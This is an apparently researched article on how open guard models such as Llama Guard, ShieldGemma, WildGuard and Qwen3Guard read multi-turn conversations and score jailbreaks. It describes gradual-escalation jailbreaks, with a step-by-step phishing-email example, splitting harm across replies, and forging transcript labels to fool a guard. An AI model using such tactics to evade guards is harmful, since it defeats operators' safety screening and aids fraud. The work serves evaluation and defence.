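# How open guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard perform on multi-turn conversations

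## Guard models and jailbreaks spread over several messages

A guard model is a language model trained to label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. A company that offers a chatbot can run a guard model beside it and block whatever the guard flags. The target model is the chatbot that the guard protects and an attacker tries to misuse. Some developers publish the weights of their guard models (the learned numbers that make up the model), so that anyone can run, test or retrain them. Three such open families are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

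A jailbreak is an attempt to get help that a chatbot would otherwise refuse. It can fit into one message, but when it is spread over several, there may be no single message that a guard model would flag. It is hard to establish how often open guard models catch these longer attacks, partly because evaluators give the models different inputs and count different things.

### Where a guard model sits

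An operator can use a guard model to screen requests, replies or both. In request screening, the guard reads the user's message before the target model answers, and a flag stops the request. In reply screening, the guard reads the target model's answer before the user sees it.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats checking user messages and checking chatbot replies as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. The moderation services available at the time did not make this distinction. A single Llama Guard model does both tasks, and only its instructions change. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a list of any violated categories. The probability the model assigns to that first word also serves as a score, so an operator can decide how high the score must be before the system blocks a message.

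A label for harm in the reply also cannot show whether the chatbot refused. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How to kill a Python process?", which is a question about stopping a computer program. An answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so they would get the same label. WildGuard therefore returns three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

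### Families, versions and sizes

Meta released the first Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, in December 2023. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters and is built on Llama 3, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. It was out by June 2024, when Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists three sizes of Llama Guard 3. The 8B model came out with Llama 3.1, which the licence text in PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* dates to 23 July 2024. The Llama 3.2 update then added a 1B text model for small devices and an 11B model that also accepts images.

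Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and reads text and images. Its weights were released on Hugging Face on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). Meta offers it as a drop-in replacement for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3, but still sees a use for the 1B version on small devices. A result for "Llama Guard" is of little use without the version and size, since the name covers four generations and models from 1 to 12 billion parameters.

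Test results for Meta's Prompt Guard do not apply to Llama Guard, though the two are easily confused. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two much smaller classifiers, of 86 and 22 million parameters, that label text "benign" or "malicious". They read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan each one.

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024. Google's *ShieldGemma* page lists three sizes for this first version, 2B, 9B and 27B, all built on Gemma 2. Despite its name, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents an image classifier, which Google built from the 4B Gemma 3 model, rather than an update to the first version. WildGuard dates from June 2024 and has 7 billion parameters and no version number.

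As of late 2026, the current versions for text conversations are Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 1 and the original WildGuard. Meta's developer site still listed Llama Guard 4 in August 2026, when the company was already naming its newer chat models Muse. Other developers have been more active. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025), and NVIDIA has Nemotron Safety Guard. In August 2026, Mistral AI announced a 3B guard model in *Introducing Shieldstral*.

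Shieldstral is one of the guards that take the operator's own rules as input each time they run. Another is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier infers the rules from examples that people labelled under them, without ever receiving the policy itself. Llama Guard combines elements of both approaches, since Meta trained it on labelled examples but also includes a list of harm categories in every input.

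### Gradual escalation

Suppose a user wants a fraudulent email that looks like it came from a bank. Most chatbots would refuse a direct request, so the user first asks why people trust letters from their bank. The user then asks for a sample letter from an invented bank for a short story, then for a more urgent tone, and finally for the invented name to be replaced with a real bank's.

This is gradual escalation, a multi-turn jailbreak that starts harmlessly and moves towards the prohibited request in small steps. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so the example has four turns. Nobody would object to any of the first three messages on its own, and even the fourth contains no alarming word.

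What a guard model should flag here depends on what the operator asks it to judge. If it judges the latest message, a request to change a name looks harmless unless the guard also has the text that contains the name. If it judges the latest reply, it has the finished email, and the fraud may be plain without any history. An attacker can make this less effective by collecting the parts in separate replies and joining them afterwards. If the guard judges the whole conversation, it has to determine the purpose of the exchange, which may be uncertain because a bank's security staff might ask for the same email to train employees. Two evaluators could label that conversation differently, each following a reasonable rule.

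A guard model can receive the whole conversation as input and still judge only one message. Meta instructs Llama Guard 4 to work this way. Developers can choose whether gpt-oss-safeguard classifies user messages, replies or entire chats, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Shieldstral accepts a request, a reply or both together.

Attackers have good reason to spread an attack over several messages. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 closed models from five American developers. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 64.9% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 7.9% to 88.3% of multi-turn attacks (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks*, 2026). The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, the report on that test, Conley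 and Chang (2026) conclude that single-message results alone may be too little to base safety decisions on. Cisco's figures are for the target models and don't show whether a guard model would have detected the attacks.

### What the measures count

In this hypothetical example, a guard model gives each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations a high, medium or low score for harm.

| Score | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
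|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 |
| Low | 20 | 80 |

If the operator blocks only high scores, the guard flags 60 of the 100 harmful conversations, a recall (detection rate) of 60%, and 5 of the 100 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Blocking medium scores as well raises recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 20%. This lowers the threshold without improving the guard. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

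AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The harmful conversation scores higher in 60 × 95 + 20 × 80 = 7,300 of them, and the scores tie in 60 × 5 + 20 × 15 + 20 × 80 = 2,200. The AUROC is therefore (7,300 + 1,100) / 10,000 = 0.84, where random scores would give 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but an operator must still pick a threshold, and two guards with the same AUROC can differ substantially in recall at a false positive rate such as 1%.

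Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. At the stricter threshold, precision is 60/65, or 92%, and F1 is 0.73. Both depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations in the test set. If the set had 10,000 harmless conversations instead of 100, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop to 11% and F1 to 0.18.

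When a guard classifies each message separately, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into one for the whole conversation. An obvious rule is to count the conversation as flagged if any message is flagged. This improves recall but also produces more false alarms, especially in longer conversations. If 2% of harmless messages are flagged and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation with ten user messages has about an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real errors probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, though not to 2%.

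Attack success rate is the share of attacks that end with the target model giving harmful help, after any guard model has acted. Suppose the 100 harmful conversations are attacks on a target model that refuses 70 of them by itself, so 30 succeed without a guard. Adding the guard with 60% recall cuts the attack success rate to zero if its 60 flags include all 30 of those attacks, but leaves it at 30% if it flags only attacks that the target would have refused anyway. If the target refuses nothing, the rate with the same guard is 40%. Recall is 60% in all three cases, so neither measure can be calculated from the other alone. Attack success rate also leaves out harmless users, so a system that blocks everyone gets 0%, the best possible score.

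Rao and colleagues found that the success rate of their jailbreak attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4% with WildGuard in place. If the same attacks ran both times, the guard stopped about 97% of those that would otherwise have worked. This is a strong result, but it covers only one combination of guard, target model and attacks. It does not measure WildGuard's recall, which would also depend on whether WildGuard flagged the attacks that failed without a guard. Rao and colleagues also report that the system did not over-refuse benign requests, but that claim needs a separate false-positive figure.

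### Cisco's test of gpt-oss-safeguard

In 2026 Cisco published a test of both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and the two general-purpose gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them. It attacked all four from the outside, with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could refine the request. The test looks at first like direct evidence about guard models and multi-turn attacks. The table gives the attack success rates.

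| Model | Single-message attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco does not give the number of attacks, but all four multi-turn percentages match whole numbers out of 98, which suggests about a hundred conversations per model. The safeguard versions did worse than their parent models in every comparison, and Cisco concludes that the safeguard mechanisms "do little to address the dominant threat: multi-turn attacks."

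Cisco tested gpt-oss-safeguard as the target of the attacks rather than as a guard model. It ran the models without custom prompts, output filtering or any other protection, and it mentions no policy text, although OpenAI trained them to read a policy and label content under it. OpenAI recommends against using them as chatbots in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In Cisco's test, an attack succeeded when the model itself produced prohibited content. Because Cisco didn't ask the models to label anything, the test yields neither a recall nor a false positive rate.

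Cisco acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is not intended for chat, and explains that it tested chat because anyone can download the weights and deploy the model that way. The result is a useful warning for operators considering this. Somewhat confusingly, Cisco describes a "Safety Reasoner" inside gpt-oss-safeguard that classifies outputs, whereas in OpenAI's report Safety Reasoner is a separate internal model with its own scores.

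OpenAI's own figures show that chat tests can be badly misleading about how well a model classifies. When used as chatbots in conversations that OpenAI describes as highly multi-turn, the safeguard models gave safe replies less often than their parent models in nine of eleven categories, at both sizes, which agrees with Cisco's results. But they beat their parents as classifiers when given a policy to apply. On an internal test that required the right label under several policies at once, the 120b safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of items and its parent on 32.5%; for the 20b pair, the figures were 43.6% and 32.1%. On ToxicChat, a public set of user requests to a chatbot, the safeguard models reached F1 scores of 79.3% (120b) and 79.9% (20b), against 76.7% and 75.9% for their parents. Ranking the models as classifiers by Cisco's attack success rates would therefore have put each pair in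 the wrong order. However, OpenAI gives no false positive rates and no classification scores for multi-turn jailbreaks, so its report does not fill the gap left by Cisco's test.

One weakness in chat might also affect classification, because a guard model reads text that an attacker wrote, and that text can contain instructions aimed at the guard. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message is meant to make the model say "access granted" against the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The 120b safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the 20b model in 51.2%, both lower rates than those of their parent models. It is an open question whether an attacker could use this weakness to get a false "safe" label. Unlike Cisco's experiment, a test of this would need to give the model a written policy and a transcript, ask for a label, and do the same with harmless conversations.

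## How each model reads a conversation

Each time a guard model runs, it receives one block of text, which the operator's software builds from a template with fixed wording and slots for content such as the policy and the messages. Llama Guard's template has room for a whole transcript, while the published templates for WildGuard and ShieldGemma have slots for one request and one reply. A guard can't use messages that are missing from its input.

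### Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues list four parts of Llama Guard's input: the policy, the party whose messages the model should judge, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. All four generations of Llama Guard include these parts, with nearly the same wording. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for the first generation, and there is a similar page for each later one.

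Llama Guard's prompt starts with the task, which is to check for unsafe content in either the "User" or the "Agent" messages (the agent is the target model). The policy comes next. In Llama Guard 1, it has six categories, each listing what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. Under criminal planning, for example, the chatbot can explain how people commit crimes, but not in enough detail to serve as a guide. From Llama Guard 2 onwards, the operator can give only the category names or add a description to each. Llama Guard 2 has 11 categories. Llama Guard 3 has 13, and its 8B version adds a fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters. Operators can also write their own categories, and the model should then ignore any harm that falls outside them.

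The transcript comes after the policy, with "User:" or "Agent:" in front of each message. It can contain one turn or many. Meta's example is a two-turn conversation in which the user asks about the colour of an apple and then of the sky. Images go into the transcript at the point where the user sent them, but the 11B version of Llama Guard 3 evaluates only one image per input.

The last part of the template tells the model what to assess. Llama Guard 1 is asked to assess the user or the agent "in the above conversation", while Meta's templates for Llama Guard 2 and both later versions specify "ONLY THE LAST" user or agent message. Read literally, this means Llama Guard 1 should answer "unsafe" if any of the user's messages is unsafe, and the later versions only if the most recent one is. An evaluator who runs Llama Guard 1 and Llama Guard 3 on the same transcripts with the official templates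 is therefore testing them on different tasks.

The answer has the same format in every generation, and the probability of its first word serves as a score. Inan and colleagues also score each category separately by running the model with only that category in the policy.

One of Meta's rules is hard to apply to a long conversation. When the model judges user input, "the agent response must not be present in the conversation". This is simple for a single message, because the target model has not answered yet. For the fourth user message, the rule could mean leaving out only the answer to that message, or all the earlier replies as well.

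Published code follows the first reading. A copy of Llama Guard 1 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes a small program that turns a list of messages into the model's input. If the number of messages is odd, the user wrote last and the model judges the user; if it is even, the model judges the agent. With three messages, the input therefore includes the agent's earlier reply even though the model is judging the user. The *llama guard moderator* for LlamaIndex, a framework for building chatbots, applies the same rule and relies on the two sides strictly alternating. If the list began with a system message, or the user sent two messages in a row, the model would judge the wrong party.

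The markers around the policy and the transcript, and the labels in front of the messages, are ordinary text that a user can also type. A message could therefore contain a fake end to the transcript, or a harmless reply that the target model never gave. The format has no protection against this, but whether it would fool the guard model is an empirical question.

### WildGuard

WildGuard's input contains no policy. It opens with a sentence describing the model as a classifier of interactions between humans and language models, then lists the three things to determine. It ends with a slot for the user's request, a slot for the reply and the word "Answers". The model outputs a line with a yes or no for each of the three labels, starting with the one for the request. To screen only a request, the operator leaves the reply slot empty, and the model answers "N/A" on the two lines about the reply.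 Rao and colleagues used this format in training and afterwards.

WildGuard's definition of harm is in its weights, so an operator can't edit it in the prompt. A company that wants to allow medical advice would have to retrain WildGuard or filter its results, whereas with Llama Guard it can delete that category from the policy.

WildGuard reads both the request and the reply before it writes its answers, so its label for the request can depend on the reply. For example, it may be more likely to label a vague question harmful if the reply describes a crime in detail. Running WildGuard on requests alone could therefore give different request labels from running it on the same requests with their replies. WildGuard also writes its three answers in a fixed order, and each can influence the next.

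Google criticises WildGuard for returning only binary labels, which give an operator no threshold to adjust. Anyone who runs the weights can still get a score by reading the probability of "yes" on each line, much as with Llama Guard's first word. These probabilities aren't part of WildGuard's documented output, so an evaluator who reports an AUROC for it needs to explain where the scores came from.

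### ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma checks one message against one rule at a time. Its input contains an instruction to act as a policy expert, the user's message under the label "Human Question", the rule, and a question about whether the message violates the rule. The model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No" and then explain its reasoning step by step. When ShieldGemma checks a chatbot's reply, the input still includes the user's message as context, but the reply is added after the rule and the question is about the reply.

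Google's *Model Page* explains that the wording of the rule depends on the task. Under the hate speech rule, a user's prompt "shall not contain or seek generation of" such content, while the chatbot "shall not generate" it. An operator who screens user prompts with the chatbot wording would leave out the ban on seeking such content. Google's policy for user input also covers messages that are harmless in themselves but written to manipulate the chatbot into producing harmful content. Many steps of a gradual escalation fit this description, but the slot holds only one message, and the evidence of manipulation may be in earlier ones.

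Google calculates the score from the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of a word's probability. T is a temperature, and values above 1 pull the score towards 0.5. The constant α also pulls it towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either word. Google set T to 1 and α to 0 in its tests. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

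Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20 for one message, with the rest spread over other words. Under Google's settings, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. It falls to 0.63 with T = 2, and to 0.70/1.00 = 0.70 with T = 1 and α = 0.1. Suppose the probabilities for a second message are 0.08 and 0.02. Its score is 0.08/0.10 = 0.80 under Google's settings, which is higher than the first message's, but 0.18/0.30 = 0.60 with α = 0.1, which is lower. Changing α can therefore change the ranking of messages and hence the AUROC. When α is 0, changing T cannot affect the ranking, but it does change which messages exceed a given threshold.

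The code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* applies a softmax, a standard way of turning a model's raw outputs into probabilities, to only the outputs for "Yes" and "No". This is the formula with T = 1 and α = 0. The example in Google's *shieldgemma 9b* prints a score of about 0.731, which means the raw output for "Yes" was 1 higher than the output for "No". The code calculates the score at the first word, before the model has written any explanation, so the step-by-step reasoning cannot improve it.

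Google runs ShieldGemma once per rule and uses the highest score to get one verdict across several kinds of harm. The paper reports results for four kinds (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech), so checking one message for all of them takes four runs, compared with one for Llama Guard.

### Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and Nemotron Safety Guard

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants of Qwen3Guard. The input to Qwen3Guard-Gen resembles Llama Guard's and contains a policy, a list of categories, a transcript and an instruction to assess only the last user query or the last assistant response. The model outputs a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and any categories that apply. When it assesses a response, it also outputs whether the response is a refusal.

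An operator can choose between two thresholds by treating "controversial" as unsafe, which Zhao and colleagues call strict mode, or as safe, which they call loose mode. This middle level could help against gradual escalation because it covers queries that contain nothing prohibited but whose intent or context someone could exploit.

Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a reply while the target model is still writing it. It adds two output layers to a Qwen3 model. One labels the user's message when the message is complete, and the other labels the reply after every token. Both give probabilities for the three severity levels. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, Zhao and colleagues flag a reply only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial. In a model of this kind, the label at each token can depend on all the text before it, so earlier turns can affect the result if the operator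 keeps them in the input.

The alternative is to run Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly as the reply grows. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by resubmitting the whole reply so far after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token reply, the model runs ten times and reads 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens of reply, while Stream reads 320. Any guard that rereads the full transcript at every turn has the same problem, which gets worse as the conversation gets longer.

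IBM's Granite Guardian checks requests and replies. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper by the software company ServiceNow on its own guard model, Granite Guardian can identify only one category of risk per run and needs a separate run to detect jailbreaks. The 8B version of Granite Guardian 3.3 can run with or without writing out its reasoning.

The template for Nemotron Safety Guard in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* has 23 categories, including "Manipulation" and "Needs Caution". It instructs the model to give an assessment "for the above conversation", which sounds broader than the instruction in recent versions of Llama Guard. But the output has one rating for "the user message" and one for the response. If the transcript contains several user messages, it is unclear which one the user rating describes.

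### The formats compared

The table summarises the documented formats. A dash marks a value that the documentation cited here does not give.

| Model | Room for earlier turns? | What the verdict concerns | Input length in tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Yes | The user's or the agent's messages in the conversation | 4,096 in training | Label, with a score from the first word |
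| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | Last user or agent message | About 8,000 | As above |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | Last user or agent message | Up to 32,000 in one test (8B) | As above |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | Last user or agent message | 163,800 in a vendor's catalogue | As above |
| WildGuard | No slot | One request and one reply | 4,096 in training | Three labels |
| ShieldGemma 1 | No slot in the published prompt | One request or one reply, under one rule | About 8,000 in training | Score from 0 to 1 |
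| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Yes | Last user or assistant message | 32,768 in a deployment example | Label with three levels |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Yes, if the operator keeps them in the input | Current request, and the reply at each token | – | Probabilities for three levels |
| Granite Guardian | Yes, in one test | Request or reply, one risk per run | Up to 32,000 in one test | – |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Has a transcript block | User message and reply, separately | – | Two labels |

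Google's *shieldgemma 9b* describes a mode in which a chat template builds ShieldGemma's input from a chat, but the prompt that Google published and trained the model on has slots for only one request and one reply.

The lengths are different kinds of limits. For Llama Guard 1, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, they are the longest inputs used in training. A model may accept longer inputs, but its behaviour on them is harder to predict. For Llama Guard 2, the figure is the maximum that ServiceNow gives, and the company left the model out of a test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens because of this limit. The figure for Qwen3Guard-Gen comes from the deployment commands in *Dedicated Endpoints*, a page about the 4B version from the hosting company FriendliAI. The figure for Llama Guard 4 comes from *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a catalogue entry by PromptLayer, which sells prompt-management tools. It is the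 least certain figure in the table because Meta's own format page gives no maximum.

A model can also accept a long input and still do badly on it. ServiceNow's long-input test used records of AI agents that plan tasks and call tools. ShieldGemma 9B flagged 3% of the unsafe records and almost none of the safe ones. On ServiceNow's collection of ordinary safety tests, it flagged 52% of the unsafe examples and 7% of the safe ones. Length may partly explain the difference, since some of the records were about four times as long as anything in ShieldGemma's training. But the records also look very different from chat, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

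The policy also takes up part of the context window, and Llama Guard 1's full policy is several hundred tokens long. If it takes 600 of the 4,096 tokens, about 3,500 remain for the transcript, enough for eight turns of 400 tokens each. Attackers can easily exceed that by asking for long replies.

A Llama Guard prompt begins with the task and the policy, and ends with the latest message and the instruction to assess it. When a transcript is too long, standard software often cuts the excess from one end, which would delete either the policy or the message that the model should judge. It is safer for the operator to drop the oldest turns and keep the rest of the prompt, although in a gradual escalation those turns may establish what the later ones refer to.

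### A harmless conversation in three formats

In a hypothetical four-turn conversation, a gardener first asks a chatbot what the small green insects on her roses are, and it replies that they are aphids. She then asks whether the ladybirds on the same plants are a problem, and it says that they eat aphids. In the third turn, she asks whether the aphids could spread to her beans, and it says that some kinds can. Finally, she asks, "What's the quickest way to kill them all without hurting the others?" The chatbot suggests spraying the aphids with soapy water in the evening.

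When Llama Guard 3 or 4 screens the fourth question, it receives the policy, the four questions, the three earlier replies and the instruction to assess only the last user message. In this context, "them" clearly means the aphids and "the others" the ladybirds. Under the stricter reading of Meta's rule, the operator would remove the replies. The word "aphids" would remain only because the gardener happened to use it in her third question. If she had written "Could they spread to my beans?" instead, the input would identify the aphids only as small green insects. For reply screening, the model receives all eight messages and assesses the advice about soapy water.

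WildGuard's request slot contains only the fourth question, without the earlier mentions of aphids, ladybirds and the garden. The model has to judge whether a request for the quickest way to kill an unnamed "them" while sparing unnamed "others" is harmful. If the operator waits for the reply and puts it in the second slot, its mention of soapy water strongly suggests that the question is about pests.

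ShieldGemma receives the same question on its own, together with one rule, and repeats the check for each of the other rules. For the rule on dangerous content, which covers harm to oneself or others, it scores "Yes" against "No" from an input that doesn't show whether the victims are insects or people. When it screens the reply, it receives both the question and the advice about soapy water, as WildGuard does.

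This example shows that missing context can make a harmless message look dangerous, although a guard might well classify this message correctly without the history, since many people ask chatbots about pests. In the fraudulent email from the previous section, missing context makes a harmful message look harmless. Restoring the history could therefore raise recall and lower the false positive rate at the same time, which moving the threshold cannot do. A test that includes only harmful conversations would miss any drop in false positives.

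### Accepting history and judging it

Llama Guard 2 to 4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen accept earlier turns as context for interpreting the last user or assistant message, but their instructions limit the verdict to that message. An unsafe request from three turns earlier should not by itself make the current verdict "unsafe".

This matters when evaluators calculate recall. In a test set of 100 harmful conversations, for example, 30 might end with something innocuous, such as the user thanking the chatbot. If an evaluator runs Llama Guard 4 once on each complete transcript, asks for a verdict on the last user message, and compares it with the conversation's label, the model's recall cannot exceed 70%, even if it follows its instruction perfectly. Those 30 conversations count as misses, although "safe" was the correct verdict on their last message. Running the model after every message and counting any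 flag would remove this limit but cause more false alarms.

Judging only the latest message is practical in a live chat, where the operator has to decide whether to let the next message through. If a user asks one prohibited question, receives a refusal and then moves on to homework, a guard that judges the whole history could flag every later message too, and the operator would have to end the conversation or delete the offending turn. An operator reviewing finished conversations to find abusive accounts needs to know whether anything harmful happened at any point, so a verdict on the last message is not enough.

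Attacks that split the harm over several replies are difficult for a guard even with the full history. The last reply may contain only the final steps of a harmful procedure and look harmless by itself. The instruction to assess only the last message does not settle whether the guard should judge that reply by its content alone or block it because of what it makes possible with the earlier ones. The people who label a test set have to make the same choice, and if their labels follow a different rule from the guard's, the score will partly measure that disagreement.

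AprielGuard, ServiceNow's own model, gives one verdict on whether the chatbot's side of a conversation contains unsafe material and another on whether the user is attempting an attack. If a user tries to manipulate the chatbot and the chatbot refuses, the first verdict can be "safe" and the second "adversarial". With a single label, the evaluator would have to decide whether a failed attack counts as harmful.

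A model may also not do what its developer's instruction says. A model instructed to judge the last message may still flag it because of alarming words earlier in the transcript, or may not use enough of the history to work out what "them" refers to. Its behavior depends largely on how many long conversations were in its training data. Tests need to measure this behavior by comparing the model's outputs for the same last message after different histories.

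### Making room for earlier turns

Developers who connect WildGuard or ShieldGemma to a chatbot have to improvise a way to give it a multi-turn conversation. The simplest way is to send only the latest request and reply, which matches the format the model was trained on but leaves out all the earlier turns.

The integrator could instead paste the whole transcript into the request slot, with labels to show who wrote what. WildGuard would then receive the history, but with the same instruction as before. Its first answer is supposed to say whether a user's request is harmful, and the "request" would now include the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot wrote something harmful in the second turn, the model may attribute it to the user. An early request that the chatbot refused would also stay in the slot and could trigger a flag at every later check.

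Joining only the user's messages keeps the two sides of the conversation separate. In the gardening example, the request slot would hold all four questions, and the reply slot would hold the advice about soapy water. But users often refer to what the chatbot said, as in "make the second one more convincing", and such a message is hard to interpret without the earlier reply. Another arrangement puts the earlier turns and the latest request in the request slot, and only the latest reply in the reply slot. WildGuard's verdict on the reply then applies to the latest reply alone, but its verdict on the request also covers the earlier turns, including the chatbot's replies.

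An integrator can also have the guard judge each exchange separately and combine the results. Every input then has the right form, but it contains only one turn, so the guard cannot recognise harm that arises only from a combination of turns. This approach can also require many runs. Screening all eight messages of a four-turn conversation under four rules takes 32 runs of ShieldGemma, eight of Llama Guard, or four of WildGuard if the integrator waits for each reply before screening.

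Google tested ShieldGemma on a set of web texts from OpenAI that resembled neither user requests nor chatbot replies. It put each text in the reply slot and left the user's prompt empty. This was a reasonable choice, but it shows that even a developer's own results can depend on which slot the text goes in. Evaluators who test WildGuard or ShieldGemma on conversations face a bigger decision, because they must fit several turns into the slots. They can also rewrite the prompt or compress the transcript. Two evaluators could therefore report quite different recall for the same model and the same attacks.

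Software can also discard conversation history that the guard model would have accepted. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library lets developers use several guard models through similar commands. According to its *llama guard* and *qwen3 guard* pages, the library takes a single user prompt and, optionally, a single reply for those models. The *shield gemma* page allows only a prompt for ShieldGemma, so developers can't use it to screen replies through the library. An evaluator who ran Llama Guard 3 through this library in the ordinary way would be testing it on single exchanges, even if the test set contained complete conversations.

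## What the models were trained to label and how they score on single messages

A guard model learns what to flag from labelled examples. Its developer collects requests and replies, has people or other AI models label each one as harmful or harmless, and adjusts the guard's weights until its answers mostly match the labels. A policy in the prompt can change which harms count, but how the guard classifies a message depends largely on those examples.

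### Training data

The table shows what the developers disclose about four training sets.

| Model | Training examples | Who or what assigned the labels | Multi-turn examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | About 10,500 request-reply pairs | Meta's in-house red team | None described |
| ShieldGemma 1 | 10,500, half requests and half request-reply pairs | Majority vote of three human raters | None described |
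| WildGuard | 86,759, of which 37,976 include a reply | GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service | None described |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Over 1.19 million | Mostly a vote among Qwen models, with some human labels | Not stated |

Meta and Google both had real multi-turn conversations but kept only the opening messages. For Llama Guard 1, Inan and colleagues started with Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Google included 14,000 Anthropic conversations in the raw material for ShieldGemma, keeping only the first message from half of them and the first request and reply from the other half. Both sets therefore omit any gradual escalation in the later turns.

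The rest of Google's raw data was 120,000 examples written by language models. Google chose 15,000 examples from the whole collection for people to label, and set aside 4,500 of those for testing. Most of the chosen examples were hard for an earlier Gemma model to classify. This uses human raters efficiently, but the examples were borderline when read alone, which is different from being harmful only in context.

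About 87% of WildGuard's training examples are synthetic. To produce jailbreaks, Rao and colleagues extracted tactics from real users' messages and combined two to seven tactics with a plain request. They disguised harmless requests in the same way so that WildGuard would not learn to treat the disguise as harmful. Only 1,888 examples come from real users' chats, and these are requests without replies. When people checked 500 of GPT-4's labels, they agreed with 92% of the labels for requests and 82% of the labels for whether replies were harmful.

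The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not state whether any training samples had several turns, although the model accepts a transcript. To assign the "controversial" label, the Qwen team trained two models on different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one flagged content more readily than the other. The team then marked a sample as controversial when the two models gave it different labels. The label's definition refers to intent and context, but a training sample could receive the label without anyone finding its context suspicious.

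Inan and colleagues' disclosures cover only Llama Guard 1 and may not hold for later versions. Rao and colleagues list the training data of Llama Guard 1 and 2 as unreleased, so outsiders can't search either set for conversations.

ServiceNow used conversations to train its guard model. In *AprielGuard*, about 160,000 of the roughly 328,000 training examples are conversational, a count that includes both single-turn and multi-turn exchanges. All of the data is synthetic.

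### A hypothesis about missing context

The fraudulent bank email shows how labels on single messages could limit a guard. In the last turn, the user asks the chatbot to replace an invented bank's name with a real one. If that message appeared alone in a training set, a labeller would probably mark it as harmless, and training would make the guard more likely to label similar messages "safe".

To learn that earlier turns can make a message unsafe, the guard would need training examples in which the same message is labeled "unsafe" after those turns and "safe" after an innocent history. Without that contrast, training does not reward the guard for using the history. If every training example is an opening message, the guard has no earlier turns to learn from.

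This suggests the hypothesis that a guard trained on single messages will often miss a harmless-looking message that completes a harmful plan, even if its input includes the whole conversation.

Rao and colleagues provide indirect support by retraining WildGuard without certain kinds of examples. Without the synthetic jailbreaks, its F1 on jailbreak prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%. Without the messages from real users, about 2% of the training set, its F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. Gaps in the training data can therefore substantially reduce performance, but they don't necessarily cause complete failure, since WildGuard still handled many jailbreaks without most of its jailbreak examples.

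The hypothesis is also open to doubt. Each guard starts as a general language model that can already follow a conversation, and training on short examples may leave that ability intact. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard 1 for only 500 steps, about one pass through the data. The guards also learn some use of context from the examples with replies, since Google's raters judged each reply in light of the request.

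Tests on conversations can help decide between these views. If the training labels are the main obstacle, adding earlier turns to the input should help little, and further training on labelled conversations should help much more. If the base model's abilities carry over, adding earlier turns should alone be enough for the guard model to catch many of the attacks it missed.

### The developers' own results

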